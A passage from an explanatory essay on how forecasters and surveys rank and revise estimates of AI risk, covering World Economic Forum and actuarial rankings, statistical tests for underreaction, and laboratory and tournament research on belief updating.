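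The organisers could instead compare the dangers in pairs, counting how many members rank one above the other. With three or more dangers, though, one majority may rank AI above nuclear war, another nuclear war above pandemics, and a third pandemics above AI, which leaves no overall order. Neither method is the correct one, so a published ranking is hard to interpret unless the organisers explain how they made it.

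### AI's place in the Davos survey

Each January, the World Economic Forum publishes a ranking of global risks based on its Global Risks Perception Survey of people in business, government, universities, international organisations and civil society. AI has had its own entry only since the *Global Risks Report 2024* (2024), so there are three results to compare.

| Edition | Survey dates | Respondents | AI, next two years | AI, next ten years |
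|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4 September to 9 October 2023 | 1,490 | 29th of 34 | 6th of 34 |
| 2025 | 2 September to 18 October 2024 | 909 | 31st of 33 | 6th of 33 |
| 2026 | 12 August to 22 September 2025 | 1,302 | 30th of 33 | 5th of 33 |

Respondents score the likely impact of each risk from 1 to 7, once for each period, and the organisers rank the risks by average score. The organisers don't ask for probabilities, so a respondent who comes to think an AI disaster is three times as likely as before, but no more damaging, may leave her score unchanged. If she had already given AI a 7, she couldn't raise it.

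The two-year and ten-year rankings are easy to confuse. The Nightly's *Tariffs and AI's downside pose top global risks for business* described AI as the issue that had risen furthest, from 30th among short-term risks the year before to fifth among long-term risks. Both places come from the same survey, and they differ because respondents expect AI to do much more harm over ten years than over two. AI moved one place on each list from the previous year.

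The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025* ranked natural resource shortages fourth over ten years, misinformation fifth and AI sixth. The *Global Risks Report 2026* ranked misinformation fourth, AI fifth and resource shortages sixth. A lower score for resource shortages would have been enough to move misinformation and AI up one place each, so AI's rise need not mean that anyone became more worried about it.

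AI's low rank among risks over the next two years surprised the World Economic Forum. AI slipped from 29th to 31st after a year in which companies released AI products to the public on a large scale, and the Forum warned against complacency. A year later, it suggested that respondents might think the danger is still distant, or might count it under more immediate risks such as armed conflict and misinformation. If the second explanation is right, respondents could become much more worried about AI-generated propaganda and rank misinformation higher without ranking AI higher.

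Answers to another question in the survey suggest growing concern about AI. The question asks people to choose the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis in the coming year, and for 2026 AI entered the top ten in eighth place. But only 4% of respondents, about 50 people, chose it, and 3% chose the risk in ninth place, a difference of about a dozen answers.

The 2026 edition is also no guide to how people reacted to the events of that year, because the survey closed in September 2025.

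### When the list itself changes

Comparing AI's ranking with years before 2023 is difficult because the entries were different. The closest one in 2022 was "Adverse tech advances", which the World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026) lists as eighth for the ten-year horizon. That entry covered other technologies as well, so AI's later sixth place shouldn't be read as a rise of two places.

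In its autumn 2023 survey, the World Economic Forum separated AI from other new technologies, added seven risks and removed several others, including failure to mitigate climate change. A risk can rise in the ranking when the organisers remove an entry above it, or fall when they split one. In the 2026 edition, three of the four risks ranked above AI over ten years are extreme weather, loss of biodiversity and critical change to the Earth's systems. If the organisers had combined these three into one environmental risk that still ranked above AI, AI would have been third rather than fifth.

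Changes of name may also explain some large movements. In 2024 the World Economic Forum moved cybercrime into the entry for crime, which then rose 16 places to 15th in the ten-year ranking. The next year, it renamed "Cyber espionage and warfare" as "Cyber insecurity", a broader term, and crime fell 14 places to 29th. It seems more likely that many respondents moved their worries about hacking to the crime entry and back than that they changed their minds about crime twice.

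Long histories of the ranking have the same weakness. Shine and Atkinson (2025), in *How have the world's risks changed in the past 20 years*, write that critical change to the Earth's systems rose from 21st in 2013 to the top ten in 2014 and has stayed there since. Yet the World Economic Forum described that risk as a new entry in the 2024 edition. The longer series must therefore combine entries with different names, so its movements depend partly on the choice of which older entries to match with the new one.

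### Following the headlines

Critics could also accuse these surveys of the opposite fault, reacting too much to the news. In the 2025 edition, armed conflict rose from eighth to first among risks for the coming year. The World Economic Forum itself said that respondents could hardly avoid thinking about the wars in Ukraine, the Middle East and Sudan. Shine and Atkinson found that armed conflict also climbed the rankings in 2010 and 2014–15, while wars were under way. Concern about an asset bubble bursting surged with the financial crisis of 2007–08 and then subsided, although a warning would have been most useful before the crisis.

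Armed conflict's jump from eighth to first is partly an effect of a change in the question. The previous year, respondents chose up to five risks from a list of 20. In autumn 2024 they chose one from a list of 33, as the World Economic Forum explains. People limited to one choice will tend to pick the most obvious risk, while those with five can add less prominent ones. In the two-year ranking, where respondents scored impact from 1 to 7 both times, armed conflict rose only from fifth to third. The organisers had also widened that entry to include terrorism, so even this smaller rise is hard to interpret.

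Reacting to current events isn't necessarily a mistake. A current war is good evidence that war will do damage over the next two years, but weaker evidence about the next ten. Respondents who were merely repeating the news would probably raise a risk in both the two-year and ten-year rankings. The actual respondents didn't do this with "geoeconomic confrontation", the survey's name for the use of tariffs, sanctions and similar weapons. In the two-year ranking, it rose from 14th in the 2024 edition to ninth in 2025 and first in 2026, as trade disputes grew worse. In the ten-year ranking, it was 16th in 2024 and 19th in 2026.

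Economic risks look more like overreaction, though two movements in each ranking are too few to establish a pattern. Over two years, inflation fell from seventh to 29th and then rose to 21st, and economic downturn fell from ninth to 19th and then rose to 11th. If respondents regularly reversed their earlier changes, the next change would be predictable, which would show that the earlier ones had been too large. But the economic outlook may have improved and then worsened.

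A survey of actuaries, who calculate risks for insurers and pension funds, gives more prominence to AI. *2026 Emerging Risk Survey Results* (Bean and Hall, 2026) reports on over 350 responses from January 2026. Participants chose which of 17 risks was likely to have the greatest impact on their own organisation during 2026, and which was likely to do so three or more years ahead. AI ranked first among the longer-term, or "emerging", risks. Earlier surveys had no separate entry for AI, only one for disruptive technology. That entry ranked outside the top five in 2022, third in 2023, first in an extra survey in the middle of that year, first again in 2024, and third in 2025, behind war and climate change.

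The rise in 2023 fits the arrival of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and suggests that a ranking can respond within months. The fall to third in 2025 is harder to explain by evidence about technology, since AI kept improving. Worries about war could have caused it. First place in 2026 isn't directly comparable with the earlier places, because AI had become a separate entry. The survey defines the risk as loss from the negative consequences of AI, which could include a costly error in an insurer's software, so first place doesn't mean that actuaries expect AI to kill large numbers of people.

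Actuaries' answers about immediate risks changed faster. At the start of 2025, 13% chose war and 12% financial volatility. By the middle of the year, after months of upheaval over tariffs, 36% chose financial volatility and war was no longer in the top three. Since each person could name only one risk, many who had chosen war may still have been just as worried about it.

Rankings also depend on who answers the survey. In Bean and Hall's separate results for over 100 senior people in the industry, 35% of those at consulting firms thought AI would have the greatest impact in 2026. At life insurers, 6% chose AI and 63% chose financial volatility. If more consultants had replied, AI would have ranked higher even if no one had learned anything new. Bean and Hall also warn that climate change may have dropped in the longer-term ranking because insurers now measure and manage it routinely and no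 longer think of it as emerging. The same could happen to AI as it becomes familiar, however dangerous it is.

Neither survey directly measures how rankings of AI risk respond to evidence. To do that, researchers would have to record people's probabilities as well as their rankings, before and after a piece of evidence. They could then see whether a ranking stayed the same because people ignored the evidence or because they revised their probabilities too little to move AI past the next risk.

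### AI's share of the total

Forecasters can also estimate how much of the total danger comes from AI. In LEAP's ninth wave, in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance of a catastrophe from AI and the chance of one from any cause. It then divided each person's first figure by their second. The median expert attributed about 30% of the risk this century to AI if progress is slow, and 67% if it is rapid. With rapid progress, the median forecasts were 10% for a catastrophe related to AI and 15% for one from any cause.

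New evidence can change AI's share of the total risk without changing its rank. The forecaster in the earlier example raised her overall figure for AI from 3.6% to 6.8% when she raised the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 60%. Suppose she puts the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 6.5% with slow progress and 15% with rapid progress. Her total then rises from 8.2% to 11.6%, and AI's share of it rises from 44% to 59%. But if the rest of the total is divided among several other dangers, AI may have ranked first before and after the change.

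Like a ranking, a share doesn't change when every risk rises or falls by the same proportion. If her probabilities for AI and for all causes both doubled, AI's share would stay at 59%. The share also depends on which catastrophes forecasters attribute to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found that those who attributed more of the risk to AI thought it was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it was hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Others considered the remaining dangers substantial in their own right. Two forecasters could therefore agree about the chance that terrorists will use AI to design a deadly virus and still disagree about AI's share, because one counts the attack as an AI catastrophe and the other as a pandemic.

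## Tests for slow revision

Nobody can look up how far a safety test or a new language model should move a forecast, which makes it hard to show that forecasters underreact. Economists have the same problem with forecasts of inflation and oil prices, and they have worked out three tests that avoid it. The tests look for patterns that would be absent if forecasters had used their information fully.

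### Revisions that predict later revisions

By the betting argument, a forecaster's expected revision should be zero. She already knows how she revised last month, so last month's revision shouldn't help anyone predict this month's. Suppose that news in January should take her from 10% to 20%, but she goes to 14% in January, 17% in February and 20% in March. Anyone who saw the January rise could have predicted the next two. If she had overreacted, going to 30% and then back to 20%, the January rise would have predicted a fall. Over many questions, reacting slowly to news produces a positive correlation between successive revisions, and overreacting produces a negative one.

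Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, called forecasts weakly efficient if past revisions predict neither later revisions nor errors. This test is weak because a forecaster can pass it even if she never read some of the relevant news. Nordhaus ran 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and the correlation with past revisions was positive in 50 of them.

The test doesn't require outcomes, so it is useful for questions about 2100. But it can mislead when the question is whether something will happen by a deadline. A correct forecast keeps falling while nothing happens, and those falls balance out only if the researcher includes the rare questions on which the event occurred and the forecast jumped to 100%. If all the questions are still open, one fall follows another and correct forecasts look slow. Median dates for AGI cause the same problem, since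 they can move later every year even if forecasters haven't changed their minds.

*Is Metaculus Slow to Update*, a LessWrong post, reports a test of this kind on about 1,000 yes-or-no Metaculus questions, using the median forecast shown to the public. Contrary to Nordhaus's result, the median tended to fall the day after it rose by a point. The author suspected noise, with a few odd forecasts pushing the median up before others bring it back down. Questions with fewer forecasts were more likely to show the reversal, which fits that explanation.

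Daily data are a poor guide to slow revision, though. If a median fluctuates by a point every day while rising six points over three months in response to news, the fluctuations will dominate the correlation and hide the rise. Monthly revisions would be more informative. The result also covers Metaculus as a whole, and its AI questions may behave differently.

### Revisions that predict errors

Once outcomes are known, a researcher can check whether revisions predict errors. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, do this with a regression:

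outcome − new forecast = a + b × (new forecast − old forecast) + random error

The constant a measures any general tendency to forecast too low or too high. If b is zero, the revision doesn't help predict the error. If b is positive, outcomes tend to be above the new forecast after an upward revision and below it after a downward one, so the forecasters didn't move far enough. A negative b means they moved too far. The same equation works for yes-or-no questions if the researcher counts an event as 100% when it happens and 0% when it doesn't.

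Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated b at about 1.2 for the average forecast of American inflation over the coming year. When that forecast rose by one point, inflation typically turned out 1.2 points higher than the new forecast. The forecast should therefore have risen by 2.2 points, and it moved a little under half that far. They found similarly slow revision in other countries and among other groups of forecasters.

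A positive b doesn't prove that anyone reasoned badly. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?*, a Substack essay, quotes Coibion and Gorodnichenko's view that their findings reflect limited information rather than irrationality. People who see only part of the news, or an unreliable version of it, are right to revise cautiously, and their forecasts look slow only to someone who has all the news.

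Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, ran the regression on individual forecasts as well as on the average. They used 22 series, on subjects such as growth, unemployment and interest rates, from two American surveys that each had about 40 professional forecasters at a time. For the average forecast, b was generally positive, but for individuals it was usually negative, so a person who raised her forecast tended to end up too high. The researchers estimate that individuals react to news about 50% more than they should. Both results can hold because each forecaster overreacts to her own information and doesn't react at all to what only the others know.

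A slow-moving median on an AI panel therefore doesn't by itself prove that its members are slow to revise. If they are like the forecasters Bordalo studied, urging them to make larger revisions would make their individual forecasts worse.

Economists disagree, however, about whether individual forecasters overreact. Jeff Fuhrer studied individual answers in one of the same surveys, together with a survey of American consumers and one of European forecasters, and concluded that respondents significantly underreact. Careless answers can also look like overreaction. If someone enters 8% when she means 5%, the slip adds three points to her revision and subtracts three points from her error (the outcome minus her forecast). That pushes b below zero even though she hasn't overreacted. Bordalo and colleagues checked for measurement error, and anyone testing an AI panel such as LEAP would have to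 do so too.

Consecutive errors in the same direction are another sign that forecasters are adjusting too weakly. Pei (2025), in *Minimizing Errors or Surprises?*, analysed 18 laboratory experiments in which students repeatedly forecast a price. The students began adjusting faster only when an error was larger than they had expected. Such a forecaster could ignore a long series of small errors that might each be chance but together were strong evidence. For most variables, Pei found no such threshold among professional forecasters, so the students may not be a good guide to expert panels.

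### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin start from the idea that a person who keeps changing her mind should, on average, be getting closer to certainty. They measure the uncertainty of a forecast p as p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in the forecast. They prove that if a forecaster revises by Bayes' rule, her expected movement over any period equals the expected drop in her uncertainty.

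Take a 20% forecast that stays put until the outcome is known. There is a 20% chance that it jumps to 100%, a change of 0.8, whose square is 0.64. There is an 80% chance that it drops to zero, a change of 0.2, whose square is 0.04. The expected movement is

0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16

The initial uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 0.16, and all of it has gone by the end.

Now suppose that news arrives before the outcome, with a one-in-four chance of justifying a forecast of 50% and a three-in-four chance of justifying 10%. The expected movement is 0.03 when the news arrives and 0.13 when the outcome does, so the total is still 0.16. But if the forecaster makes only half of each justified revision in percentage points, going to 35% or 15%, the total falls to 0.145, because the larger expected movement at the outcome doesn't fully make up for the smaller movement after the news.

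The shortfall of 0.015 is small compared with the variation between questions, so she would have to answer about 800 independent questions like this one before the shortfall was twice its standard error. The regression of errors on revisions would need only about 120, because it also uses the direction of her first move. Augenblick and Rabin's test does better on longer series. In their simulations, forecasters received up to 100 signals per question and gave each one 85% of its proper weight in log odds. With 100 such series, their test detected the underreaction 63% of the time, compared with 14% for a test of successive revisions. With ten series, their test detected it only 13% of the time.

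A forecaster who ignores the news altogether will pass this test, even though it is meant to catch slow revision. The 20% forecast that stayed the same until the outcome was known satisfied the identity exactly, while the forecaster who revised too little failed. Augenblick and Rabin point out that ignoring a signal leaves the same record as never having received it.

The identity can also be used to check forecasts without knowing how the forecaster made them. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to the website Fangraphs, whose algorithm updates each baseball team's chance of winning after every play. Over 11,753 games, the algorithm's forecasts moved about 7% less than they should have. By contrast, in a study of 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, forecasts moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. Random error would have to be implausibly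 large to explain this, and people whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to repeat the error in the second. The volunteers were paid for taking part but not for accuracy, so they may have been less careful than forecasters who stood to lose something by being wrong.

An average like this can hide opposite errors. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, 2021) found in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. A forecaster who raises her estimate of AI risk after every product launch, but barely moves it when a major safety test fails, could have a normal total amount of revision.

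### Applying the tests to AI forecasts

All three tests need many independent questions or many separate pieces of news, and AI forecasting has few of either. Some of the series that Bordalo and colleagues used have quarterly forecasts going back to 1968. LEAP had repeated only one question by spring 2026, and a single revision has no earlier one to be compared with. Kokotajlo and Lifland's three moves in a row towards earlier dates are weak evidence of slow revision, because three independent revisions, each equally likely to go either way, would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time.

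Adding questions about AI helps less than it seems to, because their outcomes share a cause. If the errors on 20 questions about AI test scores have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average is about as informative as the average of two independent errors. Adding forecasters doesn't solve this, since they are all forecasting the same events.

A shared cause can also make sensible forecasters look slow. Todd's forecasts halfway between AI's old trend and its new, faster one are an example. The faster trend lasted, so outcomes kept exceeding such forecasts. Forecasters who raised their numbers were often still too low, so the regression would give a positive b. If the trend had faded, the same forecasts would have been too high, but there is only one history of AI to test. Even decades of data may not remove this problem. Interest rates fell over most of the period that Bordalo and colleagues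 studied, and forecasters adjusted only partly to the trend, so their average forecast was systematically too high.

The movement test is particularly treacherous for small probabilities. With a little algebra, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty for a single revision from p to q comes to

(2p − 1) × (p − q)

When p is close to zero, excess movement is almost equal to q − p, the size of the rise. Suppose a forecaster who should go from 2% to 17% after a failed safety test goes only to 5%. Her excess movement is 0.029, which counts as overreaction even though she moved too little. The correct revision to 17% would have given 0.144, a larger apparent overreaction. Over many unrelated questions, falls on some would balance such rises on others, but they won't on a panel where everyone is responding to the same alarming year.

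Augenblick and Rabin advise using their approximate test only when total movement across all the questions is at least 3. A question that begins at 2% and runs until its outcome is known has an expected movement of 0.0196, so reaching 3 would take about 150 such questions. It would take about 800 if they began at 0.38%, the median superforecaster's 2022 estimate of the chance of extinction from AI. Most of the movement would come from the few questions where the event happened.

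Metaculus has enough questions for such tests, but the published analyses don't establish how its AI forecasts behave. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds that forecasts are less accurate on questions where they move more. This isn't evidence of overreaction, because a question that starts at 50% should move about 13 times as much as one that starts at 2%, and is also harder to answer. According to a comment under the post, the site's two ways of pooling forecasts have nearly the same accuracy overall but can differ significantly on AI. A result for one pool might therefore not apply to the other.

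### The records a verdict would need

To judge forecasts of AI progress, a researcher would want the same people to forecast several hundred questions every month. The questions would have fixed wording and outcomes known within about a year, and would ask for the probability of an event by a fixed date, not a median date. Many would have to be about matters that don't all depend on how fast language models improve, such as court rulings, chip exports and election results. The record should cover several years so that it includes both slowdowns and accelerations.

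The organisers should publish individual forecasts alongside the median, because the two may err in opposite directions. They should also record each time a forecaster reviews a question and keeps her forecast unchanged, so that researchers can distinguish forecasts that were reconsidered from stale ones.

To test how forecasters revise their estimates of a quantity, researchers need a measure of spread as well as a best guess. Augenblick and Rabin show that without one, no sequence of expected values is too erratic for a rational forecaster, because a small chance of an enormous value can justify almost any movement. LEAP's impact question already provides this measure, since panellists divide 100% among ten levels. Researchers can add up movement and uncertainty over the levels, and with more waves they could start to test whether the panel is revising properly.

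For catastrophe by 2100, the error regression can't be used until the outcome is known. Nordhaus's test could begin earlier, but five years of quarterly revisions give only 19 pairs of successive revisions, and with so few, chance alone could easily produce a correlation of 0.3. A quicker check is to compare a forecaster's revision with the one she said in advance she would make. This can reveal underreaction after a single event, but it can't show whether the revision she planned was right.

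## How individual forecasters revise

In a laboratory, researchers can calculate how far a person should revise an estimate, because they choose the evidence. Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1960s, and in most of them people revised too little. But the result depends on the kind of evidence, and people sometimes revise far too much.

### Conservatism and anchoring

The usual experiment uses two bags of poker chips. In a version that the psychologist Ward Edwards described in 1968, one bag is 70% red and 30% blue, and the other is the reverse. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, replacing each one before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. Asked how likely it is that this is the mostly red bag, people typically say between 70% and 80%. The correct answer is 97%. Each red chip has a likelihood ratio of 7/3 in favour of the mostly red bag,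 and each blue chip cancels out one red chip. The remaining four red chips give a combined ratio of about 30 (7/3 to the fourth power), which corresponds to a probability of 97%.

Edwards used the term conservatism for revising probabilities less than Bayes' theorem prescribes. In *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, Phillips and Edwards (1966) reported three experiments in which participants saw chips drawn from a bag and estimated which bag they came from. Participants were usually conservative whatever the starting probabilities, and the degree of conservatism did not change with the number of chips they saw. They were less conservative when each chip carried less information.

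A simple model of conservatism multiplies the evidence by a weight, w:

log odds after = log odds before + w × log(likelihood ratio)

Bayes' rule gives evidence a weight of 1. People who answer 70% to 80% in Edwards's example give it a weight between about 0.25 and 0.4. Suppose a forecaster at 2% reads about an experiment with a likelihood ratio of 10. With a weight of 0.5, she treats the ratio as about 3.2, the square root of 10, and moves to about 6% instead of 17%. A second, independent experiment with the same ratio takes her to 17%, when she should be at 67%.

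Psychologists have suggested that people may underestimate how much they can learn from each chip, combine the evidence from the chips badly, or reach a sensible belief but avoid writing down an extreme number. Phillips and Edwards's results give the last explanation some support, because their participants came closest to Bayes' rule when they answered in odds on a logarithmic scale, where a large number looks less extreme. Participants also learned more when their pay depended on their answers.

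Anchoring is a different error that can produce the same 6%. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which they spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, in front of each participant. They asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen 10 and 45% among people who had seen 65. Paying participants for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

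A forecaster's previous forecast sums up what she knew before the news, so Bayes' rule requires her to start from it. In the wheel-of-fortune experiment on anchoring, by contrast, the starting number was irrelevant to the question about the United Nations. A forecaster is anchored if she sees that the evidence points to 17% but stops partway there. Suppose she starts at 2% and covers half of the remaining distance in log odds each time she considers the question. She moves to 6%, then 10%, then 13%, without learning anything new. A conservative forecaster, who gives the evidence too little weight, might also move to 6%, but she stays there however often she returns because she has already counted the evidence. Reminding people to look again should therefore help with anchoring but not with conservatism, and organisers could distinguish the two by repeating a question when there has been no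 news.

### Strong and weak evidence

Tversky and Kahneman also found people who revised too much. They gave participants short personality sketches and asked how likely each person was to be an engineer rather than a lawyer. Some participants were told that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others were told the reverse. The odds that a given sketch described an engineer should have been 5.4 times higher for the first set of participants, but both sets gave almost the same answers. They let a few lines about someone's hobbies largely override what they knew about the mix of professions.

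In 1992 Dale Griffin and Tversky proposed a way to reconcile this with conservatism, which Massey and Wu (2005) summarise in *Detecting Regime Shifts*. They separated the strength of evidence, meaning how striking it is, from its weight, meaning how reliable it is. Suppose a coin lands on one side 70% of the time, but you don't know which. Four heads in five flips is a striking proportion from a small sample, while 32 heads in 60 flips is nearly even but comes from a large one. People find the four heads more convincing. Yet all that matters here is how many more heads than tails there are, which is three in the short series and four in the long one. The short series justifies 93% confidence that the coin favours heads, and the long one 97%. According to Griffin and Tversky, people pay too much attention to strength and too little to weight, so they overreact to small, striking samples and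 underreact to large, less striking ones.

Augenblick and colleagues looked for the point at which overreaction turns into underreaction. They showed 500 people a card from one of two decks, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds, and asked for the probability that it came from each deck. By changing the proportions, they produced likelihood ratios from 1.02 to 20. Earlier experiments with a single draw of this kind had not used ratios below 1.5, which helps explain why they found so much conservatism. Participants treated the very weakest cards as about twice as strong as they really were. In the curve that Augenblick and colleagues fitted to the answers, the weight depends on the size of the log likelihood ratio, S:

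w = 0.88 × S^(−0.24)

The weight is 1 for a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, higher for weaker evidence and lower for stronger evidence. For a ratio of 10, S is 2.30 and the weight is 0.72, so a forecaster who started at 2% would move to about 10%. If the same evidence came as ten independent items with a ratio of 1.26 each, the weight on each would be 1.25, and the forecaster would finish at 27%. The evidence justifies 17% in both cases. This is only an illustration, because the two decks were equally likely at the start, and even in a follow-up experiment the starting probability never went below 25%.

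Augenblick and colleagues think that people can usually tell which way to revise but have only a rough idea how far. They therefore pull their estimate of the evidence's strength towards a middling value, overestimating weak evidence and underestimating strong evidence. The effect was larger among participants who had less practice at the task or were less certain of their answers. Basketball fans estimating a team's chance of winning similarly overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, which are weak evidence about the result, and underreacted to baskets in the fourth, which are strong evidence.

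### When the world may have changed

AI forecasters have an extra difficulty because the process that produces the evidence can change. A surprisingly good test result might be a fluke or the first sign that progress has sped up. Massey and Wu give two examples from business. In the late 1980s Xerox saw Japanese chip manufacturers moving resources into an X-ray-based method and did the same, but the industry never switched to it. In the late 1970s the bicycle maker Schwinn dismissed the mountain bike as a fad and lost its dominance of the American market.

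Such examples are easy to pick with hindsight, so Massey and Wu tested the problem in an experiment. A computer started by drawing from an urn of mostly red balls, but before each draw it might switch permanently to an urn of mostly blue ones. Forty participants each saw 18 series of ten balls, and after every ball they gave the probability that the switch had happened. The computer showed them the chance of a switch (from 2% to 20% per draw) and the proportion of each urn's balls that were its main colour (from 60% to 90%), so they had everything they needed to calculate the right answer.

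Participants responded mainly to the balls and paid too little attention to how likely a switch was and how informative the balls were, which Massey and Wu call system neglect. In the model that best fitted their answers, participants treated a 2% chance of a switch as about 3.4% and a 20% chance as about 10%. They treated a blue ball with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 as though the ratio were about 2, and one with a ratio of 9 as though it were about 5.5. They were therefore most likely to underreact when switches were common and the balls were informative, and most likely to overreact when switches were rare and the balls were not very informative.

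In the least stable condition with the most informative balls, the median rise after a blue ball was 11.6 percentage points, when Bayes' rule called for 23.1. In the most stable condition with the least informative balls, it was 2.2 points instead of 5.6. The shortfall in percentage points was much larger in the first condition, but participants made half of the correct revision there and only about two fifths of it in the second. The fitted model is better evidence for system neglect than these raw revisions, because it takes account of the whole series of balls. *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change* reports the same pattern among 30 people who did a similar task in a brain scanner.

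In Massey and Wu's experiment, practice helped only at the beginning, although participants learned after each series whether and when the switch had happened. Forecasters of AI get such feedback much less often.

### Large surprises about AI

An AI system's gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad is an informative result in a field that changes quickly. Findings from Massey and Wu and from Augenblick and colleagues both suggest that people will underreact to such news about the speed of AI progress. A video of a robot folding laundry is weak evidence, because its makers may have chosen the one good attempt out of fifty, and people will probably overreact to it. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, also predict overreaction when a situation is complex and the signals are noisy, as is the case with much AI news.

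It is harder to predict from these experiments how people will revise their estimates of catastrophe. A participant who draws a spade knows which deck it favours, whereas people disagree about whether a more capable AI system makes disaster more likely or gives safety researchers better tools to prevent it. Augenblick and colleagues expect people who are unsure whether to raise or lower an estimate to revise it too little, because they are partly averaging the two changes. A forecaster might therefore underreact to the Olympiad result when estimating the risk of catastrophe, even if she revises properly when predicting next year's test scores.

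The type of question may also matter. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2022) found that people given the same information underreacted to it when inferring a hidden state of affairs and overreacted when forecasting a future outcome. These results suggest that people would underreact when judging whether AI progress has entered a faster phase, which is a hidden state, and overreact when forecasting next year's score on a programming test, which is an outcome.

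LEAP's panellists, however, forecast such scores too low in late 2025, after two years of surprisingly fast progress. This is compatible with Fan and colleagues' result, because people who start from a very low forecast can overreact to each piece of news and still finish too low. But it does mean nobody should assume a laboratory result applies to an AI panel without testing it there.

### Small steps in the Good Judgment Project

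Tournaments show how people revise when they have to find the evidence themselves. The largest study of this is *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020). It used over 400,000 forecasts on 481 questions from the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting competition run by an American intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015. The questions were about world politics and economics, such as whether a particular president would lose power by a given date, and half lasted less than 81 days.

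The researchers measured separately how often a forecaster revised, how much she revised, and how often she confirmed a forecast by entering the same number again. People often confuse these habits. The main analysis covers 515 people who had revised on at least ten questions and could not see anyone else's forecasts. The average participant made two forecasts per question, and her average revision was 20 percentage points. About 19% of her entries were confirmations.

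The researchers tested whether these habits were related to skill by measuring the habits on half of each person's questions and accuracy on the other half. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, a measure of squared error that runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.5, and an average forecaster without training scored 0.36. The table gives their statistical model's predicted scores for forecasters who are one standard deviation below or above average on one habit and average on the other two.

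| Habit | Below average | Predicted score | Above average | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts per question | 1.1 | 0.39 | 2.8 | 0.33 |
| Average size of revision | 10 points | 0.33 | 31 points | 0.39 |
| Share of confirmations | 1% | 0.35 | 37% | 0.37 |

The best forecasters revised often and in small steps. Superforecasters, whom the researchers analysed separately, made 5.1 forecasts per question and changed them by 11 points at a time.

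Revising in small steps and revising often seem to help for different reasons. People who took small steps had made better first forecasts, so they had less to correct. They scored higher on tests of reasoning but did not follow the news any more closely than others. Frequent revisers started no better than anyone else, but their last forecasts were considerably better. They also logged in more often and clicked on more news links.

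Forecasters don't become more accurate just by making smaller revisions. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's forecasts as though each revision had been up to 30% smaller or larger. Smaller revisions made the final forecasts up to 4% less accurate. Revisions that were 20% to 30% larger made them 0.3% more accurate, and 65% of participants would have done better with larger revisions. By this measure, forecasters underreacted slightly.

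The same researchers also applied Augenblick and Rabin's movement test and got the opposite result. Forecasts moved more than the reduction in uncertainty justified, especially among people who made large revisions. Both results can be correct. If the evidence justified a steady rise from 40% to 70%, a forecaster who went from 40% to 60%, back to 45% and then up to 65% moved too much overall but still finished too low.

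A randomized experiment within the tournament suggests that training changes these habits. About half of the participants had to complete roughly an hour of training, which taught them to start from how often similar events had happened before, to combine several sources, and to revise when they learned something new. Training made people 8–10% more accurate over the following season, and their revisions were 12% smaller. They also revised about 15% more often, though that difference could be due to chance.

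Atanasov and colleagues estimate that smaller revisions account for 29% of the gain in accuracy from training, with a plausible range of 9% to 55%. This estimate is less certain than the effect of the training itself, because the researchers randomized who received training but not the size of revisions. If training mainly improved people's first forecasts, their revisions would be smaller even if revision size had no effect on accuracy.

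### Gradual news and sudden breaks

Small revisions suit questions on which evidence arrives a little at a time. For example, ten weak pieces of evidence might together move a forecaster from 2% to 17%. If one experiment provides all of that evidence in a day, she should move to 17% that day. If she got used to small steps in a quiet period and takes only one after the experiment, she would need nine more weak pieces of evidence to reach 17%.

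Of the tournament questions where it made sense to ask whether the status quo had continued, 77% ended with no change. Atanasov and colleagues split the questions and found that small revisions clearly predicted accuracy on those where time was running out and the status quo held. On the remaining questions, the relationship was only a third as strong and could have been due to chance, although far fewer forecasters had answered enough of them to be counted. The researchers think their findings would hold in more turbulent conditions, since the tournament covered the Arab Spring and the Greek debt crisis. But they accept that the findings may not apply where large shifts are much more common, as in clinical trials, which release a few very informative results.

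Even when a trend breaks, a forecaster may be right to revise gradually. Suppose she gives a 5% chance that AI progress has moved to a faster trend. Each month she sees a test result that is twice as probable on the faster trend as on the old one. Her forecast should rise to 10%, 17%, 30%, 46%, 63% and 77% over six months. The steps are equal in log odds, but in percentage points they grow from about 5 to 17 before they shrink. If she raised her forecast by only five points a month, she would be at 35% after six months.

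The tournament study measured steps in percentage points, so its figures are hard to apply to rare events. A revision from 2% to 5% seems cautious by that measure, but it is larger in log odds than a revision from 40% to 60%.

### A forecaster's own last number

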